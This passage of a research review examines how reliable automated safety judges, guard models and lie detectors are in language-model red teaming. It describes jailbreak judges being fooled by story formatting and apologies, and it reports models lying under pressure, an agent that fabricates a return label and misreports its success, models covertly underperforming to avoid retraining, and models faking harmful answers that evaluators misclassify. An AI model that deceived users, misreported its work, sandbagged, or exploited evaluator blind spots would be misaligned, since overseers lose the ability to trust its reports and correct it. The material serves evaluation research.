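Several other studies tested the HarmBench classifier, and their results again depend on the sample. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used the 596 responses that the classifier's developers had collected to validate it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, used 100 responses from a public set of human-labelled attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) used 50 responses from undefended models and 50 from defended ones, half of which a majority of automated judges had flagged.

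| Responses | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|
| All 1,040 responses to one attack, 5% harmful | 97% |
| The classifier's own validation set | 90% |
| 400 responses to five attacks, including refusals (Mu's other dataset) | 88% |
| 100 responses, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Two samples of 50, half of them flagged by a majority of judges | 82% and 90% |
| Flagged by StrongREJECT, half of them harmful, no attack | 45% and 58% |

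The gap between 82% and 90% is four responses out of 50, so it could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the last row, because no other sample had a result close to it. That sample is also the only one made up entirely of responses that a single evaluator had flagged.

Agreement with people can vary as much between evaluators as between samples. Gao also tried three small language models as prompted judges on the validation set. They found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, compared with 97% for the HarmBench classifier. People had labelled about 45% of the responses harmful. The published error rates imply that the HarmBench classifier would label 53% of them harmful and the weakest judge 3%. Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions, and larger models would probably do better.

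The March study can't show how much harm the evaluators miss, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports human labels for 100 responses that the judge GPT-4o-mini had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 200 responses, and three other evaluators agreed on 82% to 91%.

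Of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses that it had labeled safe. The paper concludes that its reported failure rates are slightly too low, but they could be much too low. If 13% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini labels safe are harmful, a model with a reported failure rate of 5% has a true rate of about 17%. The underestimate looks small in the sample only because GPT-4o-mini labeled just half of the responses safe.

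### Is it enough that the model complied?

Some of the disagreement between evaluators and people comes from different definitions of success. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance, meaning that the model did what the user requested, from consequence, meaning that the output could plausibly cause harm. In one of their examples, a model responds to a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The model has loosely complied, but its output is unlikely to deceive anyone.

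Checking for refusal phrases would count a joke answer as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. The HarmBench classifier checks for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, while Llama Guard 3 classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The human labels in the November study combine both criteria. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and provided steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation and insults, the content also had to be capable of causing harm. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce, the attack counted as a failure.

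*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives more weight to compliance when rating responses. The top rating on its five-point scale is for a response that fully complies without meaningful reservations. The two studies could therefore label the same response differently, which makes their accuracy figures harder to compare. Nobody has relabelled one study's responses by the other's rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

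Both criteria have practical weaknesses. Most readers can tell whether a model complied, but judging by compliance counts a response as a failure even when its instructions are useless. Judging consequences takes more knowledge. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program may be able to judge whether code would work, yet be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Only the first author labelled the responses, so the study does not measure how far people would agree under its rules.

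Some errors in the table of evaluators come from a mismatch between what the evaluator covers and what the researchers wanted to count, but others are mistakes by any definition of harm. OpenAI's service made both kinds. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. It also raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3, and the refusal list identified 32 of those responses as refusals, mostly to help make bombs or other weapons. The service processed the response without the request and seems to have flagged these refusals because they mentioned weapons.

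Writing a definition of safety into a judge's instructions does not guarantee that the judge applies it. The yes-or-no GPT-4o judge with stated criteria agreed with the human labels slightly better than the one without, but the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 general and specialised judges with changed definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition differed from the one they had learned in training. Researchers can check whether a judge applies their definition by having it score a few responses that should be harmful under one definition and harmless under the other.

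### Sensitivity to style

A good evaluator should label the same harmful content the same way when its form changes. Eiras and colleagues tested four evaluators on this. They had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, news reports and stories, and had people label the new versions. These labels matched the original human labels on at least 99% of responses in every style, so the rewriting had hardly changed the content. The table shows how often each evaluator missed a harmful response.

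| Evaluator | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Responses written as stories were the hardest to classify. The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses when they were in this form. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so a single response changes it by two points, but the larger changes are hard to dismiss.

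Attackers often ask for forbidden content as part of a story. If the HarmBench classifier missed a third of the successes from a story-based attack and an eighth of those from another attack, the story-based attack would look weaker even if both worked equally well. The same problem arises when a developer changes a chatbot's usual writing style between versions.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied a different task, in which language models are prompted to judge which of two responses is safer. They tested 11 models on 2,303 pairs of responses that three people had labelled. The models agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs.

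In one test, language models judged pairs consisting of a response and a copy of it that began with an apology for being unable to respond. The content was otherwise the same, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version more often than the other by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83. Command R chose the version without the apology more often, by 49 points, while the related Command R Plus was almost neutral.

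The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, which is closer to normal use. Adding apologies to all of one model's responses changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, while the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points. Longer wording made almost no difference, and fake references to authorities slightly reduced a response's chances of winning.

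These are older models, and a judge that compares two responses may behave differently from one that labels a single response. But the apology effect matters for red teaming because models sometimes refuse a request and then fulfil it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also point out that ordinary validation would miss the problem if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, because a judge that only looks for apologies would then agree well with people. Larger judges agreed more closely with people than smaller ones but weren't consistently harder to mislead.

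### When evaluators agree with one another

Since human labels are expensive, researchers are tempted to treat agreement between evaluators as a sign that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this idea with a score for the agreement of a panel. If p is the share of evaluators that call a response harmful, the score is:

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 when all four evaluators agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged it over the responses to each of 100 harmful requests and compared the average with the evaluators' accuracy. They found no reliable connection, and for several requests the evaluators were almost unanimous but mostly wrong.

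They also collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four evaluators matched the human label. To check whether such responses are hard for evaluators in general, they took the responses that three evaluators got wrong and measured the fourth's accuracy on them. One evaluator that was right on 54% of all responses was right on only 17% of these. If the evaluators' errors were independent, its accuracy would not have changed. Wrong human labels could produce the same pattern, because evaluators that judge a response correctly are marked wrong when its label is wrong. However, the check of 90 labels suggests an error rate of about 5%, which is too low to explain most of the 971.

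Averaging the scores of several evaluators didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with panels of judges. Their best panel combined three judges with opposite biases, such as one that favoured the first response and one that favoured the second. It was less sensitive to style than most single judges, though apologies and the order of the responses still affected its judgments.

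Agreement among evaluators was more informative in the November study, at least for rejections. All eight evaluators rejected 918 responses, and the error counts imply that at most three of these were successes. The evaluators unanimously accepted only ten responses, at least one of which was a failure by the human label. Evaluators can easily agree to reject plain refusals, so this finding is unlikely to carry over to attacks that produce fewer of them.

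Automated judges often disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the kappas between pairs of judges were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66, although average results over many responses followed similar trends whichever judge the researchers used. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports stronger agreement on violence and extremism than on help with other kinds of misuse. When judges gave the same label for these other kinds of misuse, it was often mainly because one label was so common.

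*Chain of Risk* (2026) had several people and language-model judges rate a balanced set of 80 examples on a five-point scale. The kappa between judges and people on whether a final response was unsafe was 0.741, and judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The sample is small, but it shows that judges can agree with people well above chance on balanced data.

### Can a guard model's confidence show where it is wrong?

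If a red team could predict which of an evaluator's labels were likely to be wrong, it could have people read only those cases. Guard models provide a measure of confidence, the probability they assign to the label they choose. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this probability is reliable, using nine guard models and 12 datasets.

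Their measure was the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. If a model gives all its verdicts with 95% confidence and 75% of them are right, the error is 20 percentage points.

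On models' responses, the average error ranged from 11.4 points for the best guard model to 28.0 for one version of the HarmBench classifier. Most guard models gave the majority of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, including many wrong ones. People who read only the low-confidence verdicts would miss those mistakes.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues found that, on responses to attacks, the original Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5 points for text by Llama 2 and 49.4 points for text by Solar. Some of the groups of responses were small, but a confidence threshold that works for one target model may not work for another.

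High accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration. When WildGuard classified the attackers' prompts, its F1 score was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9 points. Most of that error must come from correct verdicts that the model gave with too little confidence. An F1 score of 92.8% requires an accuracy of at least 87%, so overconfidence can explain no more than about 13 points of the error.

Another of their tests suggests that guard models sometimes judge the request rather than the response. The researchers replaced each response with a single space, which is harmless whatever the request. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses a 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless requests and 16.4% after harmful ones. Nearly all requests in red teaming are harmful, so this tendency would produce false alarms whenever a response is empty or meaningless. Plain refusals are less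 of a problem, since Llama Guard 3 classified most of them correctly in the November study.

A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This moderates extreme confidence without changing any classification. Liu and colleagues chose the constant for each guard model on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average error on responses fell for most of the models, usually by less than four points, but rose from 11.4 to 14.5 for the one that had been best calibrated. Choosing the constant well requires labelled examples that resemble the texts the model will classify.

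Newer guard models have the same weakness. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard is among the most accurate at classifying harmful text, but it has a high calibration error and gives many wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The best-calibrated model in that comparison still had an average calibration error of almost nine points.

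## Does a falsehood classifier measure dishonesty?

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants someone else to believe. Whether a sentence is a lie therefore depends on the speaker's belief, which a falsehood classifier can't detect. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer, "This heater has not been recalled." The chatbot could say this in any of four situations.

| | The chatbot believes the sentence | The chatbot believes the opposite |
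|---|---|---|
| **The sentence is true** | Honest truth: there was no recall, and the shop's records show none | Accidental truth: there was no recall, but the records wrongly list one, and the chatbot denies it to make a sale |
| **The sentence is false** | Honest error: the maker recalled the heater this morning, and the records are out of date | Lie: the records list the recall, and the chatbot denies it to make a sale |

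With information about every recall, a falsehood classifier could separate the table's rows but not its columns. A classifier trained on human verdicts can't fully separate even the rows, because it learns its raters' misconceptions. If a model knew that camels' humps contain fat but said they contain water to mislead someone, it would be lying, but a classifier that had learned CommonClaim's labels would not flag the statement as false.

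A falsehood rate also counts errors from lack of knowledge together with lies. A model that makes 50 honest errors in 1,000 answers gets the same rate as one that could answer every question correctly but lies 50 times. Teaching a model more facts will lower its falsehood rate even if it lies just as often.

### Deception without a false sentence

A speaker can also deceive by leaving something out. If a user asks an AI agent to add ten songs to a playlist and remove five, the agent could truthfully report that it added ten without mentioning that it removed none. A falsehood classifier would not flag the report, because it contains no false statement.

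*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reports in 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. A language model compared each agent's account with a record of what the agent had seen and done. The model distinguished falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out an important fact the agent had already seen) and equivocation (evasive or downplaying language about a known problem). An honestly reported failure didn't count as deception.

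Even the outright falsehoods would be hard to detect from the text alone. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it created a text file with the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

A model can also deceive without making a false statement, by deliberately doing weak work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) cites studies of simulated scenarios in which models covertly did badly on tests to avoid retraining.

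### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

To measure lying, researchers need evidence of what a model believes as well as what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) gets that evidence by asking the model the same thing with and without a reason to lie. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

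The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Separately, they give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for example by making it a company's spokesperson or asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A language-model judge extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief.

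This procedure can identify all four cells of the table. Comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty. A model that believes something false but states the truth under pressure counts as lying.

In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt states the fact and then encourages the model to hide it. These examples need no neutral questions, because the researchers assume the model knows a fact stated in its prompt.

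Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten prominent ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. Many of the other replies were evasive, and no model they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

The researchers also compared 27 models by the computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). In a footnote to the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, they say that other versions of the honesty measure gave weaker correlations. They are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

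Scores on a truthfulness test such as TruthfulQA can improve from one model to the next while honesty stays the same or gets worse. Ren and colleagues criticise developers who present such results as evidence of honesty.

When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The people who wrote the pressure prompts also tested them on seven models, including versions of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, so the prompts may work better on those models than on others.

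### The newest scores

Later models have done much better on MASK, though not uniformly. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private examples and reports an honesty score, which is 100% minus the share of lies. In October 2026 the scores ranged from 42.4% to 96.3%. The top score was already 96.1% in September 2025, according to an earlier copy of Scale AI's *MASK* page.

A model's score can exceed the rate at which it tells the truth, because evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief also count as not lying. Scale Labs says that these make up roughly 25% to 35% of the results, so Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 95.3% in its "thinking" mode, may have stated its belief under pressure in only 60% to 70% of examples. A model with less consistent beliefs would score higher even if it were no more honest. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong,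 one of its creators adds that the test records lies of omission as evasion, so these also count as not lying.

In June 2026, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reported early results for seven newer models. Most still fit the earlier pattern, in which more accurate models were not more honest, but two of the most accurate models were clearly more honest than that pattern predicted.

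Training seems to matter more than size. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception, which xAI measures with MASK. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a modified version of the test, so Grok 4.20's scores may not be comparable with those on the leaderboard.

Honesty can also decline between versions. According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK in April 2026, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 at 89.1%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Mythos 5.1 described it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

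### Where lie detectors get their labels

MASK measures how often a model lies in prepared scenarios. To catch individual lies elsewhere, researchers train lie detectors, usually probes that read a model's internal activations. They get the labels by telling the model to lie, or by establishing what it believes and looking for statements that contradict it. Raters can't supply these labels by judging the text, because they can't see what the model believes.

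In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a common version of the first method. They gave the model a statement, such as a fact about blue whales, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They labeled each example only by the instruction. They left the last five tokens of each statement out of the training data so that the probe couldn't use the end of the statement to detect whether the statement was true.

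Other detectors don't need access to the model's activations. Some work by asking the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and using its answers to judge whether it was lying. Another language model can also be prompted to judge this from the whole conversation.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether activations distinguish a lie from an honest error. Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, in which case it answered wrongly, and trained a second model only on the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how much of the pattern in the activations lay outside its eight strongest components. The result was 0.165 when the first model answered wrongly and 0.077 when the second gave the same wrong answers.

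The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because only the lying model's prompts contained the trigger word. In tests on larger models without the trigger, the measure also separated lies from truths, but these tests used only a few dozen simple facts. On the smallest of these models, invented answers also scored higher than honest ones, so the measure partly reflected uncertainty.

### Detectors that fail on other kinds of lie

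A probe can detect the kind of lie it was trained on almost perfectly but fail on another kind. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses by Gemma 2 9B. The table gives each probe's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Average over ten datasets | MASK's known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | 0.374 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | – |
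| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.697 |

The score of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the standard probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered an airline executive's question about known software problems. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model departing from a role in which it was expected to lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

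The bottom row overstates how well the probes would perform in practice, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the test data. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Choosing a probe to suit the type of lie therefore helps, but in monitoring, the type is often not known in advance.

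For nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so the signal seems to be present. But these probes can also learn other differences between the honest and deceptive examples, such as their subjects, and those differences may not appear in other data.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) was built to test lie detectors on a wider range of deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

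The hardest dataset contains models' replies about whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. Tests had already shown which answers they knew, so a false "I don't know" counted as a lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the benchmark's probes had an AUC of 0.12. A judge that read the conversations was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect these lies either because the text didn't show whether the model knew the answer.

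### The same words, true and false

Llama's whole reply was "I do not know the answer" in 190 cases, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A classifier that reads only the response must give all 190 the same score, so it can't distinguish the lies from the honest replies, however well people labelled its training data.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate dishonesty from falsehood using activations. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, then built a detector from the difference between the average activations for the two roles. For Llama, the detector had an average AUC of 0.899 over five of the benchmark's datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instructions at the same layer. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the same method averaged only 0.441.

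On the lies about knowledge, this detector mostly responded to the wording. Nearly all of Llama's lies in that dataset denied knowledge, and most of its honest answers did not, so checking only for a denial gave an AUC of 0.916. On the 190 identical replies, the detector scored 0.721, within the range of scores from random combinations of activations.

The researchers then built a detector for whether the model knows an answer. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and added the same denial after each. The difference in average activations between the two sets gave a direction associated with knowing the answer. They tested it on replies with the same wording or, for Gemma, the same opening sentence.

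| Model | AUC of the knowledge detector | Upper end of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The detector beat the random range clearly on two models and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though that test included only 34 lies. Even the successes are inconclusive, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, and the detector may have responded partly to the questions.

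None of these tools is accurate enough yet to count rare lies. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were lies, a detector that caught 47% of them and flagged 1% of the honest answers would flag about two honest answers for every lie.

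### Harmful answers that are fake

A model's dishonesty can also make a red team's results wrong. Panfilov and colleagues studied models that respond to a harmful request with something that looks dangerous but is deliberately useless. This deception avoids causing harm, but the evaluator may count the response as a successful attack.

In one study, more than 80 models received harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. Neither size nor reasoning clearly explained the difference, and how often a model pretended was unrelated to its lie rate on MASK. A good MASK score is therefore little evidence that a model won't fake its answers to harmful requests.

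The researchers had models write fake harmful answers and tested eight judges on them, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and StrongREJECT. All eight misclassified fakes as real harmful answers, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard made this error least often, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to miss harmful content in general. Even StrongREJECT, which is meant to assess an answer's usefulness as well as the model's compliance, failed to distinguish the fakes from real harmful answers.

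Human labels may not solve this problem, because raters without specialist knowledge can't recognise fake answers either, and a classifier would learn their mistakes. An automated search could also earn a reward for eliciting fake answers. When Panfilov and colleagues told a model to fake its answers and then attacked it, the HarmBench classifier soon scored the responses as harmful, but a lie-detecting probe classified 96% of them as fake.

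Probes did much better here than on *Liars' Bench*. On three models with about 32 billion parameters, they flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. These rates alone don't show that the probes detected dishonesty, because only the fake answers were about harmful subjects.

The researchers therefore ran a second test with mathematics problems rewritten around harmful themes, where they could check whether an answer was right. They counted a wrong answer as deliberate if the model had solved a harmless version of the same problem. The probe's F1 score was 0.96 on QwQ-32B and 0.73 on Qwen3-32B, but only 0.08 on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 did about as well as the probes when it read the models' written reasoning, where the models often stated their plan to deceive. The probes failed on models whose written reasoning did not reflect what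 they were doing.

### Can a language model believe anything?

Calling a model's false answer dishonest assumes that the model has beliefs to contradict. A sceptic can reply that a system trained to predict text has no beliefs, only different answers in different contexts. A neutral question is one more context, so it is not obvious why the model's answer to it should count as a belief when its answer as a company spokesperson does not. The sceptic can also compare the spokesperson's false answers to an actor's lines, which are not lies even when they are false.

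In reply, Ren and colleagues define a belief, for practical purposes, as an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They exclude cases where its answers conflict. They argue that models also use these beliefs in other tasks. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which suggests that their answers depend on something more stable than the wording of a question.

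After GPT-4o had answered, the researchers also removed the pressure and asked it whether it had told the truth. Its reports matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases where it had been honest or dishonest. This is weaker support than it appears, because GPT-4o could have produced the same reports by answering the factual question again and comparing the result with its earlier reply. If so, the match would show that the model's answer is stable without pressure, but not that it was aware of lying at the time.

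Evidence from inside models is mixed too. Natarajan and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes for true and false statements made mistakes when the statements were negated. A probe that detected belief should classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as accurately as "Paris is the capital of France." Al Zami and colleagues cite a study which found that models trained to lie often don't hold the beliefs they are supposed to deny. Researchers who use such models to test lie detectors may therefore label honest errors as lies.

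Role-play is harder to rule out as an explanation. MASK leaves out obvious fiction and uses situations where the output could mislead real people, such as writing press statements. But it builds the intention to deceive into the scenario and doesn't test for it, so some of what it counts as lying may be the model following instructions. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models rose by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

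The distinction may matter little to someone who relies on the answer. If a chatbot persuades a customer to buy a recalled heater, the customer is in danger even if the chatbot was playing a salesman. MASK can also be read more modestly, as a measure of how often pressure makes a model contradict the answer it would otherwise give. That measure is useful and doesn't require a theory of machine belief. Zhang and colleagues also avoid the question, by comparing an agent's report with what it had already observed and making no claim about its intent.

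### When a falsehood classifier is good enough

A falsehood rate is the right measure if the concern is that false claims will mislead readers, because an honest error can mislead them as much as a lie. It measures lying best when the model knows the subject and lies often. The table assumes a perfect falsehood classifier and a model that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, believes the right answer to 900 of them, and is equally likely to lie whether its belief is right or wrong.

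| | Model lies 30% of the time | Model lies 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 300 | 10 |
| Lies that are false statements | 270 | 9 |
| Honest errors | 70 | 99 |
| All false statements | 340 | 108 |
| Share of false statements that are lies | 79% | 8% |

The classifier catches 90% of the lies in both columns. In the left column, most of the false statements are lies, but in the right column, more than nine in ten of the statements it flags are honest errors.

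Researchers can remove most of those errors by first asking the questions neutrally and keeping only the 900 that the model answers correctly. If the model then answers one of these falsely under pressure, it is probably lying, so an ordinary falsehood classifier can do much of what MASK does. When lies are rare, though, false alarms can still make up a large share of the answers the classifier flags.

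An even simpler method is to compare falsehood rates with and without pressure, since honest errors appear in both. For the model in the left column, the rate would rise from 10% to 34%. This increase of 24 percentage points understates the true lie rate of 30%, because a model with a false belief can lie by saying something true. The comparison would also be misleading if the pressure prompt changed the model's belief, which is why MASK avoids prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

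## How can a failure rate be estimated from an imperfect classifier?

Researchers who use an automatic evaluator often report the share of outputs it flagged as if that were the failure rate. If they know how often the evaluator errs, they can use simple algebra to estimate the true rate from the flagged share. The hard part is finding error rates that apply to the model and the attack in question.

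### From the flagged rate to the failure rate

Let α be the true failure rate. Real failures make up a share α of the outputs, and the evaluator flags a fraction TPR of them (its true positive rate). Harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − α, and it flags a fraction FPR of those (its false positive rate). The expected flagged rate p is therefore:

p = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Solving for α gives:

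α = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposed using it when language models grade other models.

The toxicity classifier of Casper and colleagues caught 76% of toxic sentences and wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the others. If it flags 1.75% of a model's outputs, the estimated failure rate is (1.75 − 1) / (76 − 1), or 1%. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true failure rate α is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when α is above it. For this classifier, that threshold is 4%.

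The estimator becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, an error of 2 percentage points in the flagged rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated failure rate. If TPR and FPR are equal, the flagged rate is the same whatever the failure rate is, and the formula divides by zero.

The estimate can also be negative, for example when an evaluator flags 1% of outputs and its estimated FPR is 2%. Researchers usually report zero in such cases, but the model may still fail sometimes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from a chatbot that takes food orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check had been set up to react only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so it ignored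 a language model's quality scores. Because the check flagged nothing, no correction could recover the true rate.

### Two models that fail equally often

The most common problem is that an evaluator's error rates differ from one target model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both fail half the time. The evaluator classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly, yet its average estimate of the failure rate is 46% for model A and 60% for model B. These figures imply the following error rates.

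| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the other model's error rates | 27% | 73% |

Correcting each model's flagged rate with the evaluator's error rates on that model gives the true failure rate of 50% for both, since (46 − 16) / 60 and (60 − 30) / 60 are equal. But if a researcher measures the evaluator's error rates only on model A and uses them for both models, the estimate for model B is (60 − 16) / 60, or 73%. The correction then widens the gap between the models from 14 points to 23. Dividing by TPR − FPR enlarges any difference in the flagged rates, including one caused entirely by the evaluator.

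Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but by the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with shared error rates changed the estimated difference (Gemma minus Qwen) to −33 points, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which contains the true difference but is too wide to show which model is more accurate.

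Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and checking whether the difference between models is close to zero. Even when this check shows no clear difference, a shared correction can still distort the comparison. On mathematics questions, for example, it turned a near tie into a deficit of 8.9 points for Gemma.

There are good reasons to expect such differences in red teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks that make a model write strange but harmless text may also produce more false positives than attacks in plain English.

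### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the comparison would make sense even if researchers knew both true rates exactly. Each rate depends on a definition of success, a population of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. If these differ between the two rates, even a perfect evaluator wouldn't make the comparison valid.

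To show how much the number of attempts matters, the researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model without any attack. They sampled 50 responses to each request, using a setting that made them highly varied, and counted a request as successful if the judge flagged any response. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study of the same requests and model reported 31% for single attempts without an attack, and 88% for the best of 17 attacks, which had about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, but much of that attack's apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from the extra attempts.

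The other condition, measurement validity, requires that the reported rates accurately measure the true ones. Evaluator errors and the choice of requests can both violate it. One of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly harmless. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects only for evaluator errors, so a model that answers such requests will have a high "failure" rate even after a careful correction.

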